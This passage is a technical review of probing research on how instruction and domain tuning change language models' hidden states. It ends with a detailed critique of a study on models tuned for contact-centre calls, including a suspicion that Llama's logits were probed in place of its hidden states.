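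Li and Subramani also probed OLMo 2 and Pythia at several points during pretraining and found that accuracy on inflection was high and stable throughout. Probes already recover common inflections almost perfectly before instruction tuning starts, so tuning has little room to improve the score. The gains reported in *Holmes* don't contradict this result, because *Holmes* covers a wider range of tasks, probes only the last layer and uses a measure that magnifies small differences.

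### Encoders and decoders

Model architecture made a bigger difference than tuning in *Holmes*. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, the five encoders had a mean winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for the six decoders. The gap was widest for morphology and syntax. Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters was less accurate than BERT, which has 110 million, on the 20 most common words in the part-of-speech tasks.

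Waldis and colleagues attribute this to the decoders' lack of right-hand context, which can give the same common word quite different representations at the start and in the middle of a sentence.

Using the last layer probably widens the gap. BERT's last layer helps predict the word at the same position, while a decoder's last layer helps predict the next word, so it doesn't have to encode as much about the current one. In Li and Subramani's averages over all layers, Pythia-6.9B is about level with BERT-Large on past tenses (96.4% against 96.8%) and slightly ahead on plurals (98.9% against 98.2%). It trails by seven points on third-person verbs. Many of these, such as "calls", can also be plural nouns, and the words that show which one is meant may come later in the sentence, where a decoder can't use them.

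### What the last layer hides

Instruction tuning can change a last-layer probe score by changing the model's output patterns, removing information throughout the model, or moving it to another layer. Probing only the last layer can't distinguish these causes. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer gives only a partial picture.

The control tasks used to check the probes don't help with this problem, because they were run only on models with up to 200 million parameters to save computing time. The models in all eleven tuned pairs have at least 7 billion.

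Tuning can also reorganise the last layer without changing how well a probe works. Li and Subramani counted how many independent directions account for half of the variation in the hidden states. In the last layer, tuning raised this number from 41 to 111 in OLMo 2 7B and from 96 to 244 in Pythia-6.9B. In the first layer, the numbers barely changed. Probes on both models recovered common inflections as well as before tuning, so a large change in the shape of the hidden states is weak evidence of whether a property is still recoverable.

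### Comparing a tuned model with single-task models

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) looked for the layers where instruction tuning has its main effect, in a paper called *Layer by Layer* (a different work from the 2025 paper of the same name). They didn't use probes, because probe scores on tasks as different as translation and sentiment are hard to compare. Their method works as follows:

1. Tune Llama 2 7B with LoRA on a collection of more than 60 tasks, each phrased as instructions.
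2. For each task, tune another copy of Llama 2 on that task alone. This is the control model.
3. Run the task's instructions through the multi-task model and the control model, and save the last token's hidden state at every layer.
4. Measure how similar the two sets of hidden states are, and compare this with the similarity between the control model and the original Llama 2.

The idea is that the control model has learned what the task requires, so a model with similar hidden states must contain similar information.

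The similarity measure is called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Suppose $Y$ holds one model's hidden states, with one row per instruction and each column shifted to an average of zero, and $Z$ holds the other's. The matrix $K_Y = YY^\top$ records how alike every two instructions are in the first model, and $K_Z = ZZ^\top$ does the same for the second. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_Y K_Z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_Y K_Y)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Z K_Z)}}$$

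where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the instructions in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other.

The original Llama 2 became less similar to the control models with depth, and the tasks differed widely. Similarity stayed high for sentiment, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning, and was low for translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. The multi-task model followed a different course:

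- In layers 1 to 9, it was less similar to many of the control models than the original was. Zhao and colleagues call these shared layers, because they seem to hold general information that many tasks use.
- In layers 10 to 15, the transition layers, it became very similar to the control models on almost every task.
- In layers 16 to 32, the refinement layers, it stayed similar, though somewhat less so.

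Other measurements also support a change in the middle of the network. From about layer 10, more directions were needed to account for 99% of the variation in the multi-task model's hidden states than in the original model's, and the multi-task model's representations of instructions clustered more clearly by task type.

Zhao and colleagues interpret high similarity between the original Llama 2 and a control model as a sign that pretraining already encoded the task. But each control model started as a copy of Llama 2 and was trained only until it stopped improving on validation data, so a model that needed little training would remain close to the original regardless of what the original encoded. Low similarity after tuning on translation shows that the hidden states were rearranged, but a probe might still have recovered the necessary information from them before tuning.

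The resemblance between the tuned models also has two possible explanations. They may encode the same facts about the input, or they may be about to produce the same kind of response. The second is possible because a model prepares its answer at the last token of an instruction, and both models had learned to answer the same instructions in the same format.

On seven tasks that the multi-task model was not trained on, the similarities varied so much that Zhao and colleagues could not identify any transition layers. Their three-part division therefore describes how one 7-billion-parameter model handles tasks it was trained on, and may not apply to new tasks or other models.

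### Models tuned for medicine

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared medical models with their base models and with general instruction-tuned versions. They ran 100 million tokens of medical articles through eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families and recorded which neurons in the feed-forward layers were active. These layers process each token separately, between the steps that mix information across tokens. A base model and its tuned versions had similar shares of active neurons at each layer, and the active neurons were mostly the same.

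This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The comparison records only whether a neuron is on or off, so a neuron whose activity doubles counts as unchanged. The researchers also measured differences by edit distance, a method for comparing spellings that lets one sequence slide along the other. This is unsuitable for neurons, because neighbouring neurons are unrelated. For example, the patterns 010101 and 101010 differ at all six neurons, but their edit distance is only 2.

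The weights of the tuned and base models were nearly parallel too, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9975. If the two sets of weights have equal length, they differ by at most about 7% of that length. The change is small, but it spans billions of weights, and the rotations that Tsatsos measured in other models show that tuning can move hidden states noticeably.

To study the difference itself, Tanwar and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and called the result a tuning vector:

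$$\mathcal{T} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then subtracted this vector from each medical model and tested the result. The medical Llama's average score on ten benchmarks fell from 72.4% to 25.3%, which they take as evidence of the vector's importance. But subtracting $\mathcal{T}$ from the tuned model gives back the base model by definition, and the same paper reports 69.5% for the base Llama. Identical models can't differ by 44 points under the same conditions, so the prompt, the special tokens or some other part of the procedure must have differed. The Qwen and Phi results roughly match their base models, as they should.

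In a second analysis, Tanwar and colleagues tested whether tuning strengthens directions that the base model's weights already favour or adds new ones. They found most of the new directions in two of the three feed-forward matrices, where only 28% of the medical Llama's tuning vector lay along existing directions, and concluded that the model stores new knowledge there. The shape of these matrices offers a simpler explanation. In Llama 3 8B, each has 14,336 rows but only 4,096 columns, so its existing directions can cover at most 29% of the available space, and a random change to the weights would give almost the same result. The equivalent figure for Qwen2.5 7B is 19%, and the medical Qwen scored 20% and 21%. Only the code and maths versions of Qwen, at 33% to 46%, are clearly above chance.

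The benchmark results are more informative. Six of the ten benchmarks appear to have only 11 to 31 questions each, so the table averages the other four. It also shows the score on one of those four, MedQA (medical licensing questions), and how often the model stopped after answering, as instructed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Four larger benchmarks | MedQA | Stops after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
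| Llama 3 8B, foundation | 60.8 | 52.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, general instructions | 63.8 | 65.8 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, medical | 68.5 | 60.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, foundation | 64.1 | 57.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general instructions | 68.7 | 63.0 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 71.7 | 66.6 | 97.9 |
| Phi-3.5, general instructions | 68.0 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| Phi-3.5, medical | 67.5 | 59.2 | 83.2 |

The medical Llama and Qwen score seven to eight points higher than their foundation models, but general instruction tuning alone produces a good part of that gain. On MedQA, the general Llama scores five points higher than the medical one. The medical Phi started from a model that already followed instructions, and its scores didn't improve. Much of the apparent gain in medical ability may therefore come from learning how to answer exam questions. The largest change is in whether the models stop when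 they should, which is output behaviour rather than medical knowledge.

### Subject areas in the hidden states

A model tuned on one field could also become worse at telling that field from others. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied how models separate questions about maths, biomedicine, law and the humanities. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the values in the last token's hidden state at every layer. A 32-layer model gives 32 standard deviations per question, and they call the resulting curve a trace.

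Traces from different subject areas followed different curves, and most of this separation remained after tuning. The researchers compared Phi-3-mini with versions tuned on maths, medicine and emotional text, and Llama 2 7B with versions for finance, law and medicine. The subjects overlapped more in the medical Llama than in the others. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, which helps to isolate the effect of domain tuning. However, judging by its name, the maths model came from a version of Phi-3-mini with a shorter context window than the one used for comparison.

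A trace reduces the thousands of numbers in each layer's hidden state to their standard deviation, which can be the same for two hidden states that point in opposite directions. Tuning could therefore rotate the directions a probe relies on without changing the traces. The questions for each subject also came from different datasets, with different lengths and formats, so differences between the curves may partly reflect the datasets rather than the subjects.

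Hipolito Garcia and colleagues then trained a classifier on Phi-3's hidden states to send each question to the most suitable version of the model. Maths questions were supposed to go to the maths model. That model alone solved 40% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and routing with the classifier raised this to 56%. They present the gain as a sign of how well the hidden states represent subjects, but a classifier that recognised every maths problem would have sent them all to the maths model and scored 40%. The improvement must come from problems that the classifier labelled as something else and sent to another version. The result shows that tuning on maths can leave a model worse at some maths problems than another version, even though its hidden states still separate maths from other subjects.

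### A base model that encodes the tool but doesn't name it

The most direct comparison between what a model encodes and what it outputs comes from tool calling, in which a model calls an outside program, for example to look up the weather. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the last prompt token's hidden states over two or three example requests for each tool. They then predicted which tool a new request needed by choosing the one whose average was most similar to the new hidden state. This probe requires no training beyond computing the averages.

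On a standard set of tool-calling problems, the probe identified the right tool from the hidden states of the Gemma and Llama base models, although the models themselves were poor at writing the call. Their instruction-tuned versions named the right tool more often than the probe identified it. We would expect this if pretraining had already encoded which tool a request needs and tuning taught the model to name it.

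Tool calls have to follow strict formatting rules, which could explain the base models' failures. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the models the beginning of a correctly formatted answer, but Gemma still did badly. The base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote good calls with or without this help, so the gap between encoding and output isn't a general feature of base models.

Tuning also left much of the encoding in place, although the information moved somewhat. When the middle-layer probes for the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B used each other's averages, they kept 78% to 93% of their accuracy.

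However, the probe may be detecting the topic of the request. "Will it rain tomorrow?" suggests the weather tool even if the model has not chosen a tool. A separate text encoder given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden states did. On a harder set with ten similar tools, the encoder scored 75%, while the hidden states of three models scored between 43% and 77%.

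Wu and colleagues tested whether a probe detects the coming tool call or only the topic of the prompt. Reordering the list of tools in the prompt sometimes changes a model's answer but not the topic, so a probe that detects only the topic should match the answers from the two orders equally often. On the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, the probe matched the answer from the correct order 172 times and the other answer 75 times, so it had picked up something about the coming call. On Qwen 3 4B, it matched each answer 76 times, and on Llama 3.1 8B the difference was too small to count as evidence (92 against 80). No model passed the test in the middle layers.

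Interventions give stronger evidence that tuned models use this information. Wu and colleagues added the difference between two tools' average hidden states to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In eight instruction-tuned models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of cases, while random changes of the same size almost never did. In the middle layers of three models, this method also worked better than raising the score of the tool's name. This direction therefore affects the model's choice of tool before the final layer, although the probe's accuracy alone could reflect the topic.

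### New information or a better route to the output

For basic grammar, the evidence favours the view that tuning changes how information reaches the output. Probes recover common inflections equally well before and after tuning, even though the same kind of training greatly changes how models respond. But basic grammar is an easy case, because probe accuracy on these properties was already near its maximum after pretraining and most instructions don't depend on them.

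*Holmes* gives some support to this account as well. Waldis and colleagues compared its rankings with those from HELM, a benchmark that prompts models to judge the same grammatical contrasts. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.05), and most of the scores from prompting were below chance. Evidently, a model can answer questions about grammar poorly for reasons unrelated to its hidden states.

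Tool calling provides the closest evidence for the second account, because a probe can recover the correct tool from the same base models that fail to call it. But until a probe on a base model clearly outperforms a classifier that uses only the request, we can't say that the base model represents which tool to call. It may represent only what the request is about, and tuning may teach it to choose a tool on that basis. Tuning would then have added information about the decision, though not about the text.

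The first account is more plausible for the middle layers of the multi-task Llama 2, where tuning clearly rearranged the hidden states, though the new arrangement could be preparation for the answer. The two accounts also become harder to distinguish with depth. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a change in how layer 12 uses information from layer 11 also changes what layer 12 encodes.

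Models tuned with LoRA allow a more direct test, because researchers can switch the added weights on and off layer by layer. If a tuned 32-layer model keeps most of its improvement with the additions to layers 1 to 16 off, the base model's lower layers must already have encoded enough for the new behaviour, and tuning mainly changed how the upper layers used it. If the improvement disappears, the lower additions probably matter, but this is less certain because the upper layers were trained to work with them. Retraining only the upper additions on top of the original lower layers would show whether the lower additions are needed. Comparing probes at layer 16 with the lower additions on and off would show whether tuning made the relevant property easier to recover before the upper layers used it.

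## A worked case: language models tuned for contact centres

Nathan and colleagues work at Observe.AI, a company whose software analyses customer-service calls. They wanted to know which properties of calls a model picks up when it is tuned on them. Their study, published in December 2023, includes every individual probe score, so readers can recalculate the averages and look for problems that are not visible in the summary figures.

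Earlier work at the company gave them reason to expect some. Kumar and colleagues had trained BERT-type models on all their conversational probing tasks at once, and the resulting models did better on two public sets of labelled telephone conversations.

### The tuning data and the ratings

The tuning set has 110,030 examples, with 2,468 instructions covering 59 tasks. These tasks include giving the reason for a call, summarising the call, listing the agreed next steps and rewriting a passage in fluent English. The text came from automatic transcripts of English calls in sectors such as online retail and logistics. The transcripts had an average word error rate of 14.3%. Some examples reuse older annotations for tasks such as sentiment and intent, while annotators wrote new questions for others. Many of the 2,468 instructions are paraphrases of each other.

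Nathan and colleagues used this set to tune Flan-T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters and instruction-tuned Llama models with 7 and 13 billion. They updated all the weights, and also made LoRA versions of the two larger models.

Annotators rated the larger models' answers on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had produced them. Most answers from the general-purpose models were bad or worse, while a substantial share of the tuned models' answers were at least acceptable. The paper reports a gain in acceptability of over 48%, but doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. If 40% of answers had been acceptable before tuning, a relative gain of 48% would raise the share to 59%, and a gain of 48 points would raise it to 88%. The paper also doesn't report the number of rated answers or whether the test included tasks absent from the tuning set.

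The improvement is large on either reading, and blind rating is a sound method. But the annotators did not rate the smaller models or the LoRA versions, so those models have probe scores but no measure of answer quality.

### Conversational scores: small averages, larger changes underneath

The table shows how macro F1 changed, in points, between each instruction-tuned starting model and its contact-centre version.

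| Task | Flan-T5 3B | Flan-T5 11B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disfluency | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −2.0 |
| Pause | −0.3 | −0.5 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Overtalk | −1.7 | −2.5 | −10.7 | +1.2 |
| Question | −0.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +2.8 |
| Speaker | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Turn length | −0.3 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Turn taking | +2.5 | +1.9 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| Token, multi-class | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
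| Token, binary | +1.8 | −3.1 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Mean of the first four (conversational) | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Mean of the next three (channel) | +0.6 | +0.1 | −2.5 | −1.6 |
| Mean of the last two (recognition errors) | +0.6 | −2.7 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Average score before tuning | 73.90 | 75.50 | 68.26 | 67.51 |
| Average score after tuning | 74.00 | 75.15 | 66.08 | 67.50 |

Three of the four averages moved by less than half a point. The fourth, for Llama 7B, fell by 2.2 points, mostly because of lower scores on overtalk and turn taking. Nathan and colleagues do not discuss this drop when they describe the results as mixed.

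The paper doesn't state how many test examples it used, but the researchers probably kept the balanced test sets of 2,000 examples that Kumar and colleagues had used. With 2,000 examples, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.05 points, and macro F1 on balanced classes is usually equal to accuracy or slightly below it. Most scores should therefore end in 0, 4, 5 or 9, and 22 of the 24 scores for pause and overtalk do.

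With test sets of that size, two independent scores near 75% can differ by up to about 2.7 points by chance. Only seven of the 36 changes exceed three points. The drops on turn taking in both Llama models and the gains on question type in three of the four models are worth following up. Many of the tuning tasks involve questions and answers, which could explain those gains.

On the binary token task, which asks whether a word is a recognition error, five of the six Llama models scored between 48.8% and 50.1%, about what random guessing would give. The task therefore adds almost no information to Llama's average, because a score already at chance can't show a loss. Without the two token tasks, the average falls by 0.5 points instead of 0.01 for Llama 13B, and by 2.6 points for Llama 7B.

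The token tasks also distort the comparison between architectures. Nathan and colleagues conclude that an encoder-decoder is better equipped to comprehend conversational properties, because T5 has higher averages than Llama in every setting. Before contact-centre tuning, Flan-T5 11B leads Llama 13B by an average of 8.0 points, but about two thirds of that lead comes from the two token tasks. These tasks put a decoder at a disadvantage because it processes each word without seeing the later ones, which often reveal the error. On the other seven tasks, the average lead is 3.6 points.

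They also report that larger models generally do better, which is true in four of the six comparisons between sizes. The foundation version of T5 scores about the same at both sizes, and the instruction-tuned Llama scores lower at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

### Llama loses on syntax, Flan-T5 slightly on semantics

For SentEval, the paper gives results only for the larger models. These are the macro F1 scores in percent, with the changes in points.

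| Task | Flan-T5 11B | Contact-centre Flan-T5 | Change | Llama 13B, instruction-tuned | Contact-centre Llama | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.0 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.0 |
| BShift | 94.19 | 92.17 | −2.0 | 85.59 | 76.79 | −8.8 |
| TopConst | 74.65 | 75.78 | +1.1 | 67.44 | 58.55 | −8.9 |
| TreeDepth | 37.24 | 38.49 | +1.3 | 32.65 | 27.92 | −4.7 |
| Tense | 89.19 | 89.59 | +0.4 | 85.19 | 82.98 | −2.2 |
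| SubjNum | 92.09 | 90.29 | −1.8 | 79.66 | 81.57 | +1.9 |
| ObjNum | 89.20 | 86.90 | −2.3 | 74.20 | 76.49 | +2.3 |
| SOMO | 74.99 | 72.99 | −2.0 | 66.90 | 63.51 | −3.4 |
| CoordInv | 77.59 | 76.59 | −1.0 | 71.68 | 70.30 | −1.4 |
| Mean, syntactic | 68.69 | 68.81 | +0.1 | 61.89 | 54.42 | −7.5 |
| Mean, semantic | 84.61 | 83.27 | −1.3 | 75.53 | 74.97 | −0.6 |
| Mean, all nine | 81.02 | 80.31 | −0.7 | 73.70 | 70.90 | −2.8 |

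Tuning lowered the overall average of both models, Llama's more than Flan-T5's, but the losses came from different groups of tasks. Llama lost an average of 7.5 points on the syntactic tasks and almost nothing on the semantic ones, where it improved on both number tasks. Flan-T5's small loss came entirely from the semantic tasks.

The SentEval test sets seem to have about 1,000 sentences instead of the original 10,000, since 25 of the 36 scores on the six two-class tasks end in 9 or 0. At that size, no single change in Flan-T5's scores would be distinguishable from chance if the two scores being compared were independent. Its mean loss on the semantic tasks is borderline, at about 1.9 standard errors. Llama's losses on BShift and TopConst are five and four standard errors, too large to come from an unlucky choice of test sentences, but they could still come from a poor training run of the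 probe or the model.

Many of the Llama scores were low even before contact-centre tuning. On five tasks (TopConst, TreeDepth, Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum), the instruction-tuned Llama scored lower than averaged word vectors did in the original SentEval study. That study measured accuracy and used far more test sentences, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model with 13 billion parameters is unlikely to encode tense worse than an average of word vectors that ignores word order, so the extraction or the probe probably missed information in Llama.

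The tuning data may also have contributed to the loss on BShift. Call transcripts are full of restarts and misrecognised words, and a model that has to answer questions about them might learn to ignore odd word order. But Flan-T5 lost only two points after tuning on the same calls, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### The claim that tuned models rely less on grammar

Nathan and colleagues conclude that the contact-centre models "rely less on encoding surface, syntactic, and semantic properties". They did not measure reliance, which would have required intervening on the models. A model could encode syntax in a less accessible form and still depend on it heavily.

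The results don't support the claim for surface properties. All six models score 100% on SentLen, and Word Content, the only other surface task in SentEval, is missing without explanation. The perfect scores are also suspicious. BERT's best layer reached 96.2% on SentLen in earlier work, and SentLen classes are based on word counts, whereas language models process tokens, so even an exact token count would put some sentences in the wrong class.

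Several things could explain this. The researchers may have used fewer or broader length classes, or their test subset may have contained only one class, in which case any probe would score 100%. They set a context length of 512 tokens for all models, so padding could also have revealed each input's length, though in tokens rather than words. Anyone with the data could rule out most of these explanations in a few minutes by counting the labels.

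Llama's syntactic scores fit the weaker claim that tuning made some syntactic and semantic properties harder to recover. Flan-T5's scores hardly fit it, and the paper describes the tuned Flan-T5 as keeping its linguistic proficiency.

The paper also credits the tuned Flan-T5 with enhanced linguistic knowledge because it scores 1.6 points higher than T5. But ordinary Flan-T5 scores 2.3 points higher than T5, and contact-centre tuning then lowered its score by 0.7. Even the 2.3-point difference may not come from instruction tuning. Flan-T5 is based on a later version of T5, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions at this size, compared with 1,024 in the original. If the researchers used the original T5, the probe had four times as many inputs on Flan-T5.

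### What the probes received

All the scores come from the last layer of T5's encoder or Llama's decoder. Even if a score falls after fine-tuning, earlier layers may still encode syntax as well as they did before.

Averaging over T5's tokens and using only Llama's last token are each reasonable choices, but the difference makes the two models' patterns of loss hard to compare. In the encoders that Mosbach and colleagues tuned on film reviews, performance on BShift fell more with one-token pooling than with averaging, so Llama's larger loss on BShift may be partly due to pooling.

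Each input also contained an instruction defining the probing task, and contact-centre tuning may have changed how the models respond to such instructions. If the instruction came after the text, the last token was the same in every Llama input. T5's average would include the instruction's tokens as well as the sentence's.

It is unclear whether the probe was linear. Nathan and colleagues call it linear, but it has a hidden layer, and they name activation functions only for the output. If the hidden layer had no activation function, the probe was linear, and Llama's syntactic loss may only mean that syntax now needs a nonlinear boundary.

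The researchers searched over 60 combinations of layer size, learning rate and batch size, and chose among them on a separate evaluation set, which is good practice. But the paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, no control tasks and no text-only baseline, so readers can't tell how much the probe memorised or how much its scores would vary with retraining.

### Were Llama's logits probed by mistake?

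The most serious doubt about the Llama results comes from one sentence in the paper, which gives the "embedding dimension" as 512 to 4,096 for the encoder-decoder models and as 32,001 and 65,024 for the decoder-only models. The first range is normal for T5 models, but the decoder-only figures are far too large for hidden states and look like vocabulary sizes.

Published model settings support this reading. Hugging Face hosts open models and maintains Transformers, a software library that many researchers use to run them.

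| Model | Width of hidden states | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, with one added token | 5,120 | 32,001 |
| Falcon 7B | 4,544 | 65,024 |

The settings for ordinary Llama 2 come from Hugging Face's *Llama-2-13b-hf / config.json*, and those for the chat model come from another file on Hugging Face. Developers often add one padding token to Llama's vocabulary, which would explain the unusual figure of 32,001. The figure of 65,024 matches the default settings in Hugging Face's *Falcon* documentation. No Falcon model appears in the results, so the researchers may have tested one and left it out.

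This mistake would be easy to make. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs* documentation, a text-generating model such as Llama returns logits by default and hidden states only on request. An encoder returns its last hidden states by default. Code that takes each model's first output would therefore get hidden states from T5's encoder and logits from Llama.

The computing times also suggest that the vectors were logits rather than hidden states. Extraction took 8 to 10 hours for Llama 13B and 1 to 2 hours for the 11-billion-parameter T5, a difference Nathan and colleagues attribute mainly to vector size. Llama's logits are more than six times as wide as its hidden states. Part of the difference could also come from running only the encoder half of T5. The researchers write that they used the last hidden layer, and their code is not public, so the evidence for logits is strong but indirect.

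If the probes did receive logits, the Llama scores are still informative, because the logits are a linear function of the final hidden state. But three things change:

- The probe becomes much larger. With 200 hidden units and two labels, it has about 6.4 million adjustable numbers on the logits, compared with 1.0 million on the hidden states. With 10,000 training examples, that makes overfitting more likely.
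- Tuning can affect the scores in a new way. Full fine-tuning also updates the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, so a probe score could change even if the hidden states stayed the same.
- The probe may pick up the model's answer. At the end of a prompt that asks about tense, the logits are Llama's scores for the first word of its reply. Contact-centre tuning could lower the probe score by changing how the model begins its answers.

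The comparison between T5 and Llama would then set hidden states against next-word scores, and say little about the two architectures.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Nathan and colleagues also probed contact-centre models tuned with LoRA. They report that these average 4.53 points below the fully tuned model for Flan-T5 and 6.13 points below for Llama. Their averages leave out the two token tasks, although the scores for those tasks appear in the same table. The first nine rows of the table show the LoRA model's macro F1 minus the fully tuned model's, in points. The other rows give average scores, with the nine-task averages recalculated from the individual results.

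| Task | Flan-T5 11B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Disfluency | −12.1 | +3.2 |
| Pause | −0.9 | −6.2 |
| Overtalk | −11.1 | −10.0 |
| Question | −3.6 | −19.4 |
| Speaker | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| Turn length | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Turn taking | −2.4 | −6.4 |
| Token, multi-class | −4.5 | −1.6 |
| Token, binary | −4.6 | −13.9 |
| Published seven-task average, full tuning | 77.94 | 73.50 |
| Published seven-task average, LoRA | 73.41 | 67.37 |
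| Nine-task average, full tuning | 75.15 | 67.50 |
| Nine-task average, LoRA | 70.62 | 61.02 |

Over all nine tasks, the gap happens to remain 4.53 points for Flan-T5, but it is 6.48 for Llama. The omission also makes the published averages look higher than those in the paper's main table. Comparing the LoRA-tuned Flan-T5's 73.41 with the starting model's 75.50 suggests a loss of 2.1 points, but the real loss is 4.9. For Llama, the same comparison (67.37 against 67.51) suggests almost no loss, but the real loss is 6.5.

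Two tasks account for 57% of the gap in each model: disfluency and overtalk in Flan-T5, and question type and the binary token task in Llama. On disfluency, LoRA is 12 points worse than full tuning in Flan-T5 but 3 points better in Llama. If LoRA had a general effect on conversational information, the two models' results should be more similar.

At least one of these scores looks like the result of a failed probe. Llama's 36.29% on the binary token task is well below the 50% expected from random guessing and close to the 33% expected from always giving the same answer. The fully tuned model was already at chance, so LoRA had nothing to remove. If the LoRA score were also at chance, the gap between the two kinds of tuning would shrink from 6.5 to 4.9 points.

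The results are surprising because LoRA normally disturbs a model less than full fine-tuning does. In reinforcement learning experiments, *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a total weight change about seven times smaller with LoRA, which left the input vectors and the output matrix unchanged. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tested how well models kept their earlier abilities. After tuning on programming instructions, a fully tuned model scored 0.414 and a LoRA model 0.509. After tuning on maths instructions, the scores were almost level, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA with a large inner width.

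Those scores measure what models output, so they don't directly contradict lower probe scores, but they make it unlikely that LoRA inherently destroys more information than full fine-tuning.

The training settings are a more likely cause. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but can cause more at high learning rates. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) kept the inner width at 8 and made the starting values of the LoRA weights a hundred times larger, which raised one measure of change in the hidden states from 0.06% to 44.2%. Nathan and colleagues don't report the inner width or the learning rate for their LoRA models.

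Other comparisons find little difference between LoRA and full tuning once the settings are right. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained an encoder to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 random seeds per method. With a learning rate chosen separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.5% and full tuning 84.1%. The better learning rate raised LoRA's average by 1.9 points and cut its standard deviation between seeds from 2.0 to 0.65 points. In a smaller check, *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found an average difference of 0.04 points between the two methods, although the effect went in opposite directions under the two methods in about a third of individual cases.

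Nathan and colleagues present their gap as a trade-off between saving memory and performing well on tasks. They measured only probe scores for the LoRA models, so they did not test this trade-off. Annotators might have found the LoRA models' answers just as good.

### How the researchers explain their results

Nathan and colleagues suggest that general and contact-centre models may differ in decoding, the process that turns internal states into text, rather than in their representations. This resembles the view that tuning mainly changes how a model uses what it already encodes. Their experiment is poorly suited to testing this idea. After the last layer, Llama only applies the output matrix and chooses a token. If the probes received logits, only the choice of token remained. Few of the differences between a good call summary and a bad one could arise that late.

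A better version of the idea is that a difference arises while the model is writing the summary. The model computes new hidden states for each of the hundreds of tokens it writes, but the researchers probed only the states for the input, so they would have missed such a difference.

They also suggest that the probing tasks may be unsuitable, because single utterances don't capture how a conversation develops. This is convincing, since finding the agreed next steps in a call requires a model to connect an offer with its acceptance several turns later, and none of the nine tasks tests that. Their annotators judged answers on consistency, relevance and fluency, which have no obvious connection with whether a model encodes overtalk.

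They tentatively attribute Llama's lower SentEval scores to its decoder-only architecture. That could help explain why Llama scores lower than T5, but not why it scores lower after tuning than before, since tuning didn't change its architecture.

The paper lists the small number of architectures, the single probing method, the incomplete set of tasks and the private data as limitations. It suggests trying a probe that uses attention to choose among the tokens. The list omits the choice of layer, the instructions in the prompt and the lack of repeated runs, all of which affect the main comparison.

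### A rerun that would settle the question

A rerun should start by extracting Llama's hidden states again and checking that they are 5,120 numbers wide. If the 7.5-point syntactic loss disappears, the logits caused it, and the remaining experiments can concentrate on the conversational tasks.

The researchers would need four kinds of model in each family: the instruction-tuned starting model, a fully tuned contact-centre model, a LoRA version with a separately chosen learning rate, and a control copy tuned on general instructions. All the tuned models should receive the same number of weight updates, because Mehrafarin and colleagues found that larger tuning sets changed BERT's probe scores more. Tuning each kind three times would show how much the scores vary between runs.

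A rerun of the probes could follow Cheng and colleagues, who use the full SentEval sets and a linear probe at every layer. With 10,000 test sentences instead of about 1,000, a semantic loss of 1.3 points in Flan-T5 would be about six standard errors instead of 1.9. The rerun should include Word Content, a small MLP probe and both kinds of pooling for both families. Each sentence should go through the model once by itself and once with the instruction.

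Because the calls are private, outside researchers have difficulty checking the results. The two public telephone datasets that Kumar and colleagues used could replace the private calls in some conversational tasks, and the company could publish its probes' predictions for every test item without publishing the calls.

The pattern of results would identify the cause of Llama's syntactic loss:

| Where the loss appears | Most likely cause |
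|---|---|
| Only with the instruction in the prompt | Tuning changed how the model responds to the instruction |
| Only in the last layer | Tuning changed the states that prepare the next word; earlier layers still encode syntax |
| Only with last-token pooling | The information is on other tokens |
| Also in the copy tuned on general instructions | Further training in general, not the calls |
| In sentences from novels but not in calls | The model adapted to spoken language |
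| In every condition, but not in the control copy | Contact-centre tuning made syntax harder to recover |

Annotators should also rate answers from all these models, including the LoRA versions and the control copy. If the control copy's answers improved as much as the contact-centre model's, the gain would more likely come from practice at following instructions than from knowledge of calls. A strong general-purpose model would also be a useful comparison. In *Probing the Depths of Language Models' Contact-Center Knowledge for Quality Assurance*, Ingle, Sachdeva and colleagues later tested eight models on evaluating calls, and larger ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best.

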